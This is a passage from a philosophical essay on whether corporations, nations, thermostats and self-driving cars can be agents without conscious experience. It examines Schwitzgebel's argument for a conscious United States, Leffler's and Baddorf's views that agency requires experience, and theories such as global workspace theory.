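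In the comments on the post, the philosopher Luke Roelofs proposed a variant in which the members' experiences make up the group's experience, much as neural events make up ours. The group would not notice its members' separate experiences, and no member would be aware of the group's experience as a whole. Schwitzgebel thought this was close to his own position, since he means only that group experience arises from people roughly as materialists think our experience arises from neurons.

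Only an experience that belongs to the group itself threatens the claim that corporations are agents without experience.

### Four ways to respond

Schwitzgebel's conclusion is conditional. He doesn't say that the United States is conscious, only that materialists should think it probably is. Schwitzgebel, in *The Weirdness of the World*, leaves readers four choices:

- accept that the United States is probably conscious, however strange that sounds;
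- reject materialism;
- take the argument as a challenge, and find a plausible materialist criterion that the United States fails;
- stop theorizing, and insist that rabbits are conscious and countries are not.

He dislikes the last of these and prefers to keep the other three open. The book later argues that alternatives to materialism have equally strange consequences. Most materialists will therefore want to try to meet the challenge.

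One possible criterion for consciousness is language, but this excludes dogs and human infants, and the United States would seem to meet it, since it issues statements. Another is having neurons connected as they are in a brain. This excludes the United States, but it also excludes supersquids, and Schwitzgebel asks which feature of neurons is supposed to matter. Andy Clark's suggestion that consciousness depends on fast, synchronized activity in the brain is more specific. As a general requirement, it would exclude a country whose messages take minutes or days. Schwitzgebel objects that it would also exclude aliens who behaved just like us but processed information one step at a time. A materialist might reasonably accept that consequence. We have never met such aliens, and it isn't obvious that our guesses about them should outweigh a theory that explained experience well in the animals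 we know.

List accepts the challenge too, and argues that groups integrate too little information to be conscious.

### Whether imagination is a good guide

Our inability to imagine a country having experiences is weak evidence that no groups are conscious, though many people reject Schwitzgebel's conclusion simply for that reason. Bryce Huebner, whom List quotes, replies that it is just as hard to imagine how a mass of neurons, blood and bones could have experiences. We accept that brains have them even though we can't picture how. Huebner had already disputed the assumption that only individuals have minds in *Distributing cognition* (2008).

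In the eighteenth century, Leibniz imagined walking around inside an enlarged brain as if it were a mill, and said that nobody inside would be inclined to attribute consciousness to the machinery. Schwitzgebel thinks we may be in the same position with respect to the United States, because we see its forms, meetings and phone calls up close and can't imagine that together they make up something conscious.

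Block recognized this difficulty in 1978, when he asked whether a lump of "quivering gray stuff" was intuitively any better suited to experience than a crowd of little men, and admitted that it might not be. But we know that a brain can support experience, however unlikely it looks, because each of us knows that we have experiences and we have found out that we have brains, whereas we have no such knowledge about groups.

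Huebner's reply therefore weakens one objection to group experience but gives no reason to believe in it. According to Schwitzgebel, Huebner accepts group consciousness only under hypothetical conditions and doesn't say that any existing group has it. Surveys suggest that the intuition against group consciousness is partly cultural, which is another reason not to rely heavily on that intuition.

### Are nations really like the aliens?

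The step from the aliens to the United States is the weakest part of the argument. We are willing to say that supersquids and antheads have experience because they hold conversations, write about their dreams and generally act like us. The United States does none of this as a country. The State Department describes American policy, but not what it is like to be the United States.

Schwitzgebel relies on rabbits to fill this gap, since they don't describe their experiences either. But he gives two possible grounds for thinking that rabbits are conscious. One is that their behaviour is moderately sophisticated, and the other is that their bodies and brains resemble ours. Both kinds of support are available for squidbits, because they behave like rabbits and have the same sort of nervous system as supersquids, whose experience we have already accepted. The United States has only the first, because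 it isn't built like any intelligent being that describes its experiences.

This matters because our confidence that rabbits are conscious depends heavily on their physical resemblance to us. Schwitzgebel introduces them as "a lot like us, biologically and neurophysiologically". If a machine made of wood and string behaved exactly like a rabbit, many materialists would be much less sure that it felt anything. They can accept that all of his aliens are conscious and still leave open whether the United States is.

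Words such as "monitor" and "respond" may also not describe the same thing in both cases. The American army goes round the mountain because soldiers and officers see it. No insect in an anthead understands Shakespeare, so the anthead's understanding must come from how the insects interact. David Chalmers raised a version of this worry with Schwitzgebel, without endorsing it, suggesting that most of the country's abilities might come from the abilities of individual people, with relatively little added by the relations between them. To show why the worry is appealing, Schwitzgebel imagines a mammoth controlled by two little people who sit in its hump and talk. We would attribute experience to the two people, but probably not to the mammoth.

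Schwitzgebel answers that 300 million people exchange far more information than two, and that individual parts of a conscious animal can also do most of the processing for a task. A rabbit's visual system, for example, may detect a snake more or less by itself and then pass the result to the rest of the rabbit. The example of the three directors also supports him somewhat, because their board's position on a question didn't depend only on their own views about it. Still, keeping a set of commitments consistent is fairly abstract, and while it gives a group something like a belief of its own, it is far from clear that it gives the group anything like a rabbit's fear.

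The country's statements about itself are also weaker evidence than they look. François Kammerer argues that if a system acts as though it were conscious only because its parts have conscious thoughts about the whole, then the whole is not conscious. Schwitzgebel asks why a part's thoughts about the whole should deprive the whole of experience, and Kammerer's principle does look designed to produce the answer he wants. But there is a more modest version of the argument. When a diplomat says that the United States is angry, we can explain the statement by what she and her superiors believe about the United States. When you say that you are angry, we can explain that by your neurons, but none of them has beliefs about you. The diplomat's statement therefore gives us much less reason to suspect a further mind behind it, though it doesn't rule one out.

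Schwitzgebel says that readers who distrust science fiction can skip the aliens and ask directly whether the United States has the properties that scientists treat as signs of consciousness. The argument then depends more on the list of properties, and terms such as "sophisticated information processing" are broad enough to cover a rabbit, a country and quite possibly a stock exchange. A detailed theory might separate them, but Schwitzgebel says no materialist has yet worked out a general theory in enough detail to show what it implies for actual groups.

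### The Copernican argument

In 2015, Schwitzgebel defended the premise about aliens mainly by saying that denying it would be chauvinistic. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) defend it more fully in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. They call a being behaviourally sophisticated if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation. They assume that such beings have evolved, or will evolve, at least a thousand times in the observable universe, or about once for every billion galaxies.

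Unless they have evidence to the contrary, cosmologists often assume that we don't occupy a special place in the universe. Schwitzgebel and Pober extend this to consciousness, arguing that we would be inexplicably lucky if humans were conscious and nearly all other sophisticated species were not. They conclude that we should attribute experience to any behaviourally sophisticated alien unless we have a specific reason for doubt, such as the discovery that it can't learn flexibly or is solid wood inside.

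In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel (2026) use the same reasoning against philosophers and scientists, including Block in recent work, who emphasize that humanlike consciousness might require our particular biology. Pober and Schwitzgebel reply that an alien's experience could be very unlike ours. They argue that the thousand or more sophisticated species will differ substantially in what they are made of and that some of the different ones will be conscious, so experience doesn't require one particular kind of material.

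This makes the premise that aliens would be conscious considerably more plausible. It helps less with the premise that scattered or composite aliens would be, because someone who thinks that a conscious being can't have conscious parts will regard the insects in an anthead as a specific reason for doubt. It also does little to support the claim that the United States is conscious, because the country is made of the same biological material as we are and the doubt is about how it is organized. We also wouldn't be suspiciously lucky if people had experience and countries did not. Countries can pursue goals and fly spacecraft because they contain people, so we don't have to explain why their sophisticated behaviour would arise without any experience.

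### Whether the argument reaches a corporation

Schwitzgebel has not extended his conclusion to companies. In the 2015 paper he asks whether Exxon-Mobil is conscious if the United States is, and answers, "I don't know". In the book he asks the same about Google and expects a messy answer.

Size alone does not rule out consciousness in companies, at least if we accept Schwitzgebel's way of counting connections. A company with 100,000 employees has three thousand times fewer people than the United States, which would give it about 30 billion connections. Schwitzgebel notes that if mice are conscious, fewer than 100 million neurons are enough. At a thousand connections per neuron, a mouse would have at most about three times as many connections as the company.

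In some respects a company is a better candidate for consciousness than a country. Its goals are usually clearer, and a central office can change what the whole organization does, as Grove and Moore eventually did at Intel. But a company is less self-contained. Schwitzgebel points out that the United States feeds, houses, heals and defends its own parts, much as an animal does. Most companies leave this to others, and their employees spend much of their time outside the company. He doesn't think a conscious being has to be an organism, so this difference doesn't settle whether companies are conscious, but it removes one of the similarities he uses to make a conscious country seem less strange.

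Fred Dretske's objection to Schwitzgebel is also a bigger problem for companies than for the United States. Dretske held that a conscious being's representations must be its own and can't depend on the intentions of others. Calling a column of mercury a thermometer, for example, doesn't make it conscious. Schwitzgebel replies that Americans are parts of the United States, so its representations arise from within. One could say the same of a company and its staff, but many of a company's purposes and categories come from outsiders, such as shareholders who want a return or regulators who decide what counts as a profit.

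Corporate language is especially poor evidence of corporate feeling. Block observed that if his robot winced, the best explanation would be that somebody had designed it to imitate us. Schwitzgebel and Pober similarly argue that if designers build a robot to copy the outward signs of consciousness for an audience, we can't infer consciousness from those signs. A company's apology is a close parallel. BP's apology, which was intended for the public, used the words a remorseful person would use, but we would expect those words from a well-advised company whether or not it felt any remorse.

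The argument as it stands therefore doesn't give us good reason to think that an ordinary corporation has experience, though it does make it harder to be sure that none does. A materialist who accepts that the United States is conscious would have to explain why a company with a million employees is not, and would probably find no sharp point between that company and a corner shop at which experience disappears. But the case that the corner shop is conscious is very weak even on Schwitzgebel's criteria, because a handful of people who talk to each other are much more like the mammoth with two people in its hump than like an anthead. So a small firm with a board that keeps its commitments consistent could be an agent without experience, even if some very large organizations do have experience.

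## The view that agency requires experience

Some philosophers agree that corporations feel nothing and conclude that they are not agents in the full sense. They accept that a board can adopt positions and that staff can carry them out, but they think a person's agency involves more than this. If these philosophers are right, corporations aren't examples of agency without experience, because corporations lack both.

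### The moral argument

The main argument of *Zombies Incorporated* starts from how we may treat companies. In the 1980s, critics objected to French that if corporations were moral persons, we would owe them the rights of persons, which is absurd. Leffler revives this objection but drops the word "person", because its meaning is unclear and we may owe moral concern to things that are not persons. He speaks instead of standard agents, which have humanlike minds. Higher animals can be standard agents, and so could gods and aliens if there are any. He doesn't speak simply of "agents" because some philosophers count even bacteria as agents. His argument has two premises:

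1. If something is a standard agent, we ought to treat it with an important type of moral concern.
2. We ought not to treat corporations with that type of moral concern.
3. So corporations are not standard agents.

Leffler gives three examples of the concern in the first premise: we should respect a standard agent's autonomy, care about its welfare and not punish it too harshly. He takes welfare to consist in satisfied desires, partly because this theory is the easiest to apply to companies. Companies probably can't feel pleasure, but many philosophers think they have desires.

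For the second premise, Leffler points out that we don't let companies vote or join political parties, and that most of us would be alarmed if we did. He then imagines a president settling a national wage dispute. The workers want 5% more, and the employers want to invest the money. Advisers say that either decision would satisfy the same amount of desire, and that profits, employment and GDP will be the same in the longer run. He thinks the workers' desires obviously matter more. Finally, he compares a climate-change denier whose car burns a great deal of fuel with a coal-based energy company that does as much damage and spreads similar misinformation. He says we may shut the company down or break it up, but we may not kill or mutilate the driver.

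G. E. Moore held that common-sense beliefs are more likely to be true than philosophical theories that contradict them. Leffler makes the same kind of comparison. He is more confident that we may close the coal company than he could be in any theory that implies it is our moral equal.

Kenneth Silver, who thinks corporations deserve moral consideration, suggests that we may owe them the same sort of concern that we owe people, but that they value different things, such as the security of their assets. Leffler answers that we treat companies worse than people, not just differently. We also deny children the vote, but that is because they are immature, and they get it when they grow up. He says his examples involve no comparable difference between a company and a person.

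However, voting does involve such a difference. An owner can easily set up a hundred companies, and each would bring another vote. If people could copy themselves that easily, we would have to restrict their votes too, and nobody would infer that the copies were not agents. The other two examples are stronger. Closing a company doesn't end a life that anyone is living, and the workers will enjoy their higher wages in a way that no company enjoys an investment. But these examples mainly support the view that experience matters to what we owe someone. Leffler himself notes that agency may only accompany whatever makes us concerned about standard agents. If that is experience, the argument shows that corporations lack something people have, which List already accepts.

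### Zombies that only mimic agency

Leffler's explanation of why corporations are not standard agents is much more ambitious than the argument itself. He grants that functional beliefs and desires are "the rudiments of an important form of agency", but denies that they make something a real agent. He argues that a mental state can be unconscious, but its owner must be able to experience it. On his view, corporations can't experience anything, so they have no mental states. They are zombie agents, and we mistake them for real ones because the two look alike from the outside.

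In support, Leffler considers whether we might owe corporations less because they lack some other property, such as goals, intellectual abilities or membership of a larger system like an ecosystem. Corporations can have or at least imitate each of these, so none of them explains their lower status. He concludes that the lack of experience explains both why corporations have this status and why they are not standard agents. But he inferred that they are not standard agents from their lower status. Once we have explained why we owe corporations less, we don't also need to deny that they have minds.

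Szanto (2014), in *How to share a mind*, also compares groups with zombies, but to defend the idea of group minds. He calls his view a "zombie conception of group minds" and argues that, for all we know, several people could literally share a mind. A functionalist like List would agree that a mind doesn't require experience, because functionalists define beliefs and desires by what they do. To this extent, Leffler is restricting the word "agent", for the sensible purpose of highlighting an important moral difference. But we could express the same difference by saying that corporations are agents to which we owe less.

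Leffler distinguishes being morally respectable from being merely notable. If something is respectable, its moral status limits what we may do to it in our own interests. If it is only notable, we must take it into account, but we may do so in whatever way suits our interests. For example, we may destroy a nuclear bomb or a dangerous species of bacteria and at most commemorate it in a museum, and we may let a firm fail because its toothpaste tastes bad. Leffler thinks corporations are at most notable, perhaps as cultural objects, and wonders whether IKEA is something like a Swedish pyramid. He admits that the distinction may seem ad hoc, and would say that if all moral status involves respect, corporations probably have none. Either way, the distinction concerns what we may do to a company, which can still set prices and enter markets even if we may close it at will.

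### Baddorf on minds and accountability

Baddorf (2016), in *Phenomenal consciousness, collective mentality, and collective moral responsibility*, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He argues that corporations and similar groups cannot have experiences, that having a mind requires the capacity for experience, and that only something with a mind can be accountable for what it does.

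Baddorf bases the second claim on a theory of Terence Horgan and Uriah Kriegel's. As he describes it, a mind has a core of conscious states and an outer layer of unconscious ones, such as memories, which count as mental because they have the right causal connections to the core. A company has plenty of stored information but no conscious core to connect it to. Baddorf thinks the theory gives the right answer in a wide range of cases. It implies that viruses have no minds and that Galen Strawson's "weather watchers" do. The weather watchers are imaginary beings that have experiences but no ability or disposition to behave in any way.

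The weather watchers are a problem for functionalists about the mind, and they also weaken the link between minds and agency. If something can have a mind without being able to act, we should at least ask whether something could act without one. Baysan (2022) defends roughly that view in *Are Propositional Attitudes Mental States?*, arguing that attitudes such as beliefs and desires are not mental states and that some groups have them without having minds. Someone who agrees with him can accept Baddorf's first two claims and still hold that companies are agents.

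A defender of group minds might also suggest that a company borrows a core from its employees. Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with a poor memory who writes everything down in a notebook, and argued that the notebook is part of his mind. A company's records might likewise be part of its mind, since they are closely connected to its employees' experiences. Baddorf replies that the notebook would extend Otto's mind, not create a second one. Similarly, a shared office calendar might be part of each employee's memory without giving the office a memory of its own.

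Baddorf's claim about accountability depends on David Shoemaker's division of responsibility into three kinds, each tied to different reactions. We can admire or despise someone's character (attributability), be pleased or disappointed by their judgement (answerability), and be angry with them for slighting us (accountability). Baddorf allows that groups can be responsible in the first two ways. His example is an Air New Zealand flight that crashed into Mount Erebus in 1979, after nobody had told the pilot about a change to the autopilot's route. Investigators found that no individual had been responsible for telling him. Baddorf thinks we could still fault the airline's judgement in relying on informal messages, though this was standard practice at the time. But he thinks the airline can't be accountable, because the anger involved in accountability is meant to make the offender feel what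 it was like to be the victim, and an airline can't feel anything.

*What it might be like to be a group agent* criticizes Baddorf for relying largely on intuition to claim that groups can't have experiences. His other reason is that if they could, we might have to avoid hurting them, which would conflict with our ordinary morality. This reason is weak because our morality could be wrong. But Baddorf limits his claim to groups that exist or that we could reasonably expect to create, and most functionalists agree with him about those. Their better reply is that his conclusion is compatible with corporate agency. A company that is answerable makes good and bad decisions, which is close to what List means by calling it an agent. Baddorf gives us a reason to avoid one kind of anger at companies, but his argument doesn't show that we should stop explaining their actions by what they want.

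### Whether beliefs require consciousness

Other critics argue that the beliefs and desires in List's definition require experience. If so, a corporation without experience doesn't meet the definition, and functionalists can't reply that the critics mean something else by "agent".

*Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis* (Overgaard and Salice, 2019) summarizes an argument by John Searle that starts from the fact that we always think of things under some aspect. Lois Lane, for example, believes that Superman can fly but not that Clark Kent can, although they are the same man. Searle holds that only consciousness can explain how a state comes to represent something under one aspect and not another. Since he thinks that only individuals are conscious, he concludes that groups have no intentional states of their own, that is, no states that are about something.

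A functionalist can reply that differences of aspect also show up in behaviour. Suppose a bank has listed the same woman as two customers, under her maiden name and her married name, and it lends to her under one name but turns her down under the other. To explain the bank's decisions, we have to say how it represented her in each case, but it isn't clear why we would also have to mention any experience. Baddorf raises a different problem. Searle allows for unconscious mental states as long as they could become conscious, but parts of our visual system seem to have states that can't. If those states are mental, Searle's condition is too strict even for people.

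Overgaard and Salice offer an argument of their own about belief only. To believe something is to take it to be true, and they argue that you take something to be true only if you are disposed to judge consciously that it is. Most of your beliefs are unconscious at any given moment, and you keep them while you sleep, but you would make the judgement if the question came up. A company without experience can't make conscious judgements. One might object that access consciousness is enough, since a company can retrieve its positions and act on them. Overgaard and Salice doubt that anything could have access consciousness without experience.

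Overgaard and Salice may be right about the ordinary concept of belief. In the factory case, a director who privately thinks that the factory will be ready in time can consciously judge that the company is committed to denying it. But this is the director's judgement about the company, not the company's own judgement. Overgaard and Salice say that their argument doesn't rule out group states that merely resemble beliefs. A functionalist could therefore accept their argument and replace "beliefs" with "belief-like states" in List's definition, which would still apply to exactly the same companies. He would have to give up List and Pettit's claim that groups literally have beliefs, which would be a real concession, but mostly one about the word "belief".

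*What it might be like to be a group agent* credits Robert Rupert with the more general claim that intentional states require phenomenal ones, which implies that groups without experience have no mental states. If this were true, no amount of functional organization would be enough to make a state about anything. But some philosophers, including Dretske, find a simple sort of intentionality even in tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age. If they are right, Rupert's claim can hold only for a richer kind of intentionality, and we would need a separate argument that agents must have that kind.

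In *Against Group Cognitive States*, Rupert sets experience aside because he thinks the case against group minds might otherwise be too easy. He asks instead what a group's mental states would explain. When Microsoft hires Sally, for example, committee members vote for her, one employee sends her a letter and another arranges her pay. Rupert thinks these people's thoughts and actions, together with the documents they pass around, explain the whole event, so an additional intention belonging to Microsoft would explain nothing more.

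Critics reply that we could eliminate Sally's thoughts on the same grounds, because her neurons explain everything she does. Rupert answers that neurons and thoughts belong to different sciences, whereas Microsoft's intention would duplicate explanations that psychology already provides. List would presumably object that what employees do often depends on the company's official position, which may not match what most of them think. Rupert can treat that position as something the employees read in a file. This is a disagreement about facts, and if Rupert is right, corporations are not agents even in the functional sense. But his argument doesn't rely on any claim about experience, so it doesn't support the view that agency requires it.

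### Derived intentionality

Searle could say that the bank's two entries refer to a woman only because clerks read them that way. Words on paper are the standard example of such derived intentionality, since they have no meaning apart from the people who use them. Tuomela makes a general claim of this type about groups, holding that their beliefs and intentions are only derived.

Manuel Velasquez draws a similar contrast, according to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026). He says that individuals have intrinsic intentionality because each has a conscious mind in which beliefs and purposes literally exist. In his view, we only treat a company as if it had intentions, either by analogy with people or because some authority, such as the law, has declared that we should. Kriegel links genuine intentionality to consciousness because he thinks that a genuine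 representation always represents something for someone, and that only a conscious being can be that someone.

Baddorf also proposes a source for a company's derived intentionality. Following Kriegel, he suggests that a company's state is about falling demand, for example, if an ideal observer would find it useful to interpret the state that way. He then argues against corporate accountability on the grounds that whether someone deserves our anger should depend on facts about them, not on what an observer finds useful. The objection is good if Baddorf is right about the observer, but a functionalist wouldn't accept that proposal. For List, a state is a belief because of its effects inside the company, whether or not anyone interprets it.

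The functionalist can add that the source of a state's meaning doesn't settle what the state does. A company's sales forecast uses words and numbers whose meaning comes from people, but once the company has adopted the forecast, it affects how much the factories produce. We didn't invent our language either, and we got many of our goals from our parents. Tuomela's supporters can reply that we at least understand the words we learned. Someone who recites a sentence in a language they don't know is not expressing a belief, and a company seems to understand its forecast only because its employees do. However we define "agent", this reply raises a serious doubt about whether a company could have any beliefs if nobody in it were conscious.

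### Conscious members

That doubt is also the biggest problem with using corporations as examples of agency without experience. Every large corporation today has conscious members who do its perceiving and most of its deciding. Intel learned about Japanese yields because its engineers went to Japan and looked. A perfume company presumably has no experience of smell itself, but it chooses its products partly by how they smell to its testers.

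The claim that agency doesn't require experience can mean that an agent need not have any experience of its own, or that there could be an agent even if no experience were involved anywhere. If corporations are agents and feel nothing, the first claim is true, but the second doesn't follow. Similarly, the fact that a company has no eyes doesn't show that a contract can be read without eyes or anything that does their job.

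The difference is especially important for thermostats and self-driving cars, because they have no conscious members. If corporations can act only because their members consciously notice, understand and choose things, then we can learn almost nothing from corporations about whether a car could be an agent.

A functionalist might reply that a company uses the information its members provide, not their experiences. If a zombie replaced one of Intel's engineers and reported the same yields, Intel would do the same thing. This is true, but only because zombies by definition behave as we do, and whether anything could do all of the engineer's work without experience is part of the question. A more helpful point is that if nobody at Acme wants the new product line, Acme's desire for it can't simply be a desire that someone there experiences. This shows that a company's attitudes are not the same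 thing as its members' experiences, but it doesn't show that the company could have attitudes if its members had no experiences.

Stephanie Collins goes further and argues that corporations experience moral emotions through their members. If she is right, corporations are not examples of agents without experience of their own. Leffler objects that people would then feel a company's shame or fear much as they feel their own, so harsh punishment of companies should trouble us, but it doesn't. Yet it often does trouble us when a court's decision costs thousands of innocent employees their jobs. A simpler objection is that the shame belongs to the employees who feel it.

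### A firm run by software

When you warn the police by flipping a light switch, you do it by reaching for the switch, a motor routine that doesn't consist of further actions. When a company does something, it usually acts through people, who have plans and motor routines of their own. Rupert briefly allows that a company with an automated factory might be an exception and depend less on its members, because the factory could carry out the company's decisions much as a body carries out a person's.

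His factory would automate only what the company does, and people could still make the company's decisions. But software might do the perceiving and deciding too. Fourie reports List's view that agency is possible in biological, social and electronic "hardware", which suggests List would have no objection in principle to such a company being an agent. The following example extends these arguments but isn't taken from any of the writers above.

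Imagine a firm with thirty employees that sells spare parts for washing machines. Over several years, its owners replace the buyers and accountants with programs and the warehouse staff with robots. Finally, they replace the three directors with three programs that vote as the directors did. The firm still checks its new positions against its old ones and revises them when they conflict, and its customers notice no difference. If the firm was an agent in the functional sense before the replacements, it still is, since the definition concerns only what the firm's states do. Anyone who thinks the employees' experience was essential has to say that the firm stopped being an agent at some stage, or gradually became less of one, although its behavior stayed the same. That view is possible, but it would be hard to say which replacement made the difference.

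Leffler and Baddorf wouldn't have to say this. They think the firm had no experience of its own when people ran it, so on their accounts it never had a mind to lose. The example is a bigger problem for Tuomela's view. Nobody in the automated firm understands its forecasts, so their meaning would have to come from the people who wrote the programs or from outsiders such as customers. If the programmers had died and the firm had moved into a market none of them had considered, it would be less natural to say that its plans have only the meaning the programmers gave them, although it would still keep its records in a human language.

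An automated firm would therefore be a much better test of the claim that there can be agency with no experience anywhere. But we would have to know that the programs felt nothing, because otherwise the firm would again have conscious members. Studying corporations wouldn't tell us whether the programs felt anything. And if a single program ran the whole firm, the agent would arguably be the program, and the company would only be its legal form. The question would then be whether a machine can be an agent without experience, and corporations would no longer help us answer it.

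The objection that a self-driving car only carries out other people's goals would also apply to the automated firm, since the firm's owners set it up to make money for them. Shareholders set up ordinary companies for the same reason, but the people who run an ordinary company can come to care about something else and change its purpose. There would be a good answer to the objection only if the automated firm could change its purpose without such people.

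## Theories of consciousness applied to thermostats, self-driving cars and corporations

A thermostat or self-driving car that was an agent and felt nothing would be a clearer example of agency without experience than a company with human staff, because it has no conscious members. But not everyone accepts that such machines are agents, and whether they feel anything depends on which bridge principle is correct.

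### What the three systems do

Suppose you set a thermostat to 20°C and the room is at 18°C. The thermostat compares its reading with the target and switches the heating on. When the room reaches about 20°C, it switches the heating off. Engineers call this a feedback loop because what the device does changes what it measures next. A basic thermostat has no memory and makes no forecasts, so if somebody leaves a window open in winter, it will keep the heating on even as the heat escapes.

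A self-driving car also measures and acts, but it does much more in between. Its software uses data from cameras and other sensors to identify lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and so on. It works out where the car is, for example by comparing the sensor data with a stored map, and then predicts what everything nearby might do. A child standing at the kerb next to a ball may stay there or run into the road, and the car has to allow for both. The software then compares possible manoeuvres and chooses one that is safe and still gets the passenger to the destination. This cycle repeats many times a second. In some designs a single trained neural network performs most of these steps, so they don't always correspond to separate parts of the software.

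A corporation's feedback loop runs through people and documents. If a manufacturer's orders fall by 10%, its sales offices report the drop, the finance department lowers the forecast, the board decides to cut production, and the factories cancel a shift. Weeks later, new reports show whether the cut was large enough. A company can also change its own target, which thermostats and self-driving cars normally don't do. Its board can switch from pursuing growth to pursuing profit, and it can change what the sales offices have to report. But the loop is slow, and managers may ignore what they hear, as Intel's did when a colleague in Tokyo warned them about Japanese yields.

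### Whether a thermostat has beliefs

On List and Pettit's definition, a thermostat's reading functions as a belief and its setting as a desire, and it acts on both by switching the heating on or off. McCarthy (1979) made the same claim about belief in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, writing that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". On his account, a thermostat can believe only that the room is too cold, too hot or about right.

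McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford, held that attributing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. It is easy to legitimately attribute beliefs to a thermostat because we know exactly how it works, but for the same reason we learn little by doing so. McCarthy thought such attributions were most useful for systems whose structure we hardly know.

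McCarthy also proposed a test for deliberate action. A machine's output is deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different and the rest of our description of the machine stayed the same. If the heating comes on at a reading of 18°C but would have stayed off had the thermostat been set to 17°C, the thermostat seems to heat the room deliberately. McCarthy adds that such claims may have a definite meaning only within an approximate theory. For example, if two ski instructors disagree about why a student fell, a film of the fall can settle the argument because both accept the same rough theory of skiing. Similarly, the claim that the thermostat acted on its target makes sense if we describe the device by its target and its reading, but has no obvious place in a description of metal strips and electrical contacts.

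Daniel Dennett's 1987 work on the "intentional stance" made the same observation about thermostats widely known. Taking this stance means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. McCarthy could accept List's reply that a mechanical explanation of the thermostat is enough, since this is a point about usefulness and the thermostat still satisfies the definition. To exclude it, List would have to add that something is an agent only if our best explanation of it mentions beliefs and desires. That would fit his argument for corporate agency, which relies on our best theories of firms. But a company would then stop being an agent if economists found a simpler explanation of its behavior, even if the company itself hadn't changed.

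The mechanical explanation is much less helpful for a self-driving car. McCarthy points out that even with a program's complete code, we usually can't observe its state directly, and that a full simulation might be a billion times too slow. He also says that we can often correct a fault by first diagnosing it as a false belief and then looking at the details of the program. If a car brakes hard for a plastic bag, an engineer will want to know that the software mistook the bag for an animal. A complete record of the numerical operations would be nearly useless to her. So List's reason for dismissing the thermostat doesn't apply to the car.

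The car's goals still come from its passengers and engineers, but the functional definition doesn't require a system to choose its own goals. The car has to reconcile those goals, for example when overtaking a cyclist would save time but add risk. It can't decide to give up driving, whereas Intel could give up memory chips. A self-driving car therefore seems to be an agent in the functional sense, with a much narrower range than a corporation.

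### If agency or information is enough

List surveys three families of bridge principles, which link experience to agency or cognition, to brains, and to information processing. The simplest principle in the first family is that every agent has experience, which covers corporations and any thermostat that counts as an agent. List includes robots here but doesn't mention cars, though the same reasoning covers a self-driving car. If this principle is true, there can't be an agent without experience, at least in our world. List objects that it probably attributes experience to many things that have none, and he wonders what evidence we could ever have that a simple robot or a thermostat is conscious.

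One could instead require agency or cognition above some level of complexity. This would presumably exclude the thermostat, and whether it excluded the car would depend on the level. List thinks some group agents might qualify, provided they inherit the relevant abilities from their human members, but he finds it hard to set the level without being arbitrary. Requiring language would again exclude dogs, and any sharp threshold ignores the idea that people are more conscious than mice.

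In his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, David Chalmers makes a more basic objection to treating complexity as a requirement for consciousness. He argues that complexity matters only because of what it makes possible. Living things, for example, must be complex to adapt and reproduce. Someone who says a car is too simple to feel anything should therefore be able to say what more complexity would do, and Chalmers thinks this is remarkably hard.

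The commentary replies to Dan Lloyd, who had used small neural networks as models of conscious experience. One of them, NETtalk, picks out important distinctions in the sounds of English. Chalmers says that if a network this simple can be a model of consciousness, so can a thermostat, which also turns an input into an output and picks out the most important distinction in temperature, between hot and cold. Lloyd had emphasized that a network can hold several pieces of information on top of one another, but Chalmers doesn't think this is essential. He imagines a traumatized creature that has lost every sensitivity except to hot and cold, and says it would still have experience, though of a very simple sort.

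Chalmers then looks for a stricter requirement that would exclude thermostats. Requiring the ability to report experiences is too strict, because it would also exclude dogs and cats. Requiring the ability to think about experiences is doubtful, since a dog might see things without being able to think about seeing them. Judging by human colour vision, the essential requirement seems to be that a system makes certain distinctions and uses them to control its behaviour. A thermostat does this too, so Chalmers concludes that it is "just possible" that there is something it is like to be one.

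His example of the traumatized creature shows at most that a conscious being could have very little to be conscious of. The creature was an ordinary conscious animal before the trauma, and its brain may still be doing whatever makes experience possible, so the example doesn't show that a device that only distinguishes hot from cold has experience.

In 1995 Chalmers proposed the double-aspect view of information, which List summarizes. On this view, information has a functional aspect, its causal role in physical processes, and a phenomenal aspect, the possibly tiny amount of experience that goes with it. On a simple reading, experience occurs wherever information is processed. List states that this includes thermostats and group agents, and it clearly includes self-driving cars. List's main difficulty with the view is that it doesn't explain how the many small bits of experience add up to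 one unified mind. The difficulty is especially serious for companies, because a company's payroll program, its sales office and each of its employees all process information, and the view doesn't determine whether the company has an experience of its own in addition to theirs.

### The global workspace

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars introduced in 1988, is more selective. It holds that information is conscious when it is in the workspace, a limited store whose contents the brain broadcasts to many specialized processes, such as those for vision, memory and movement. These processes work in parallel and mostly separately, and their results compete for a place in the workspace. Once you recall a name, for example, you can say it, write it down or try to picture the person.

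Part of the evidence comes from experiments in which each eye sees a different picture. People's experience switches back and forth between the two pictures rather than mixing them. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) explains that this suggests conflicting information has to compete for a limited space.

Under global workspace theory, a thermostat seems clearly not to be conscious. It has one reading and one switch, so it has nothing to broadcast and no separate processes to receive it. None of the papers discusses the thermostat under this theory. In *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel notes that on the simplest version of the theory we could easily build a conscious machine. His example is a self-driving vehicle in which a hub links a memory to a few modules that take in information and a few that produce outputs.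 He adds that anyone who doubts that such a vehicle would be conscious can't straightforwardly accept the simplest version.

List says that the theory also permits group consciousness in principle. A group agent would need only a workspace that combines and redistributes information in the right way. The obvious candidate in a company is the board or senior management, because departments work in parallel, only a few matters reach the agenda, and decisions go back to the departments.

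The usual objection to global workspace theory is that it explains access to information but leaves out experience. In *Facing Up to the Problem* (1995), Chalmers reserves the word "consciousness" for experience, and List quotes his complaint that nothing in the theory explains why we experience the information in the workspace. If the theory only concerns access, a company with a workspace has awareness, which List already grants to companies. Defenders reply that, in practice, wide availability of information is central to what we mean by conscious experience.

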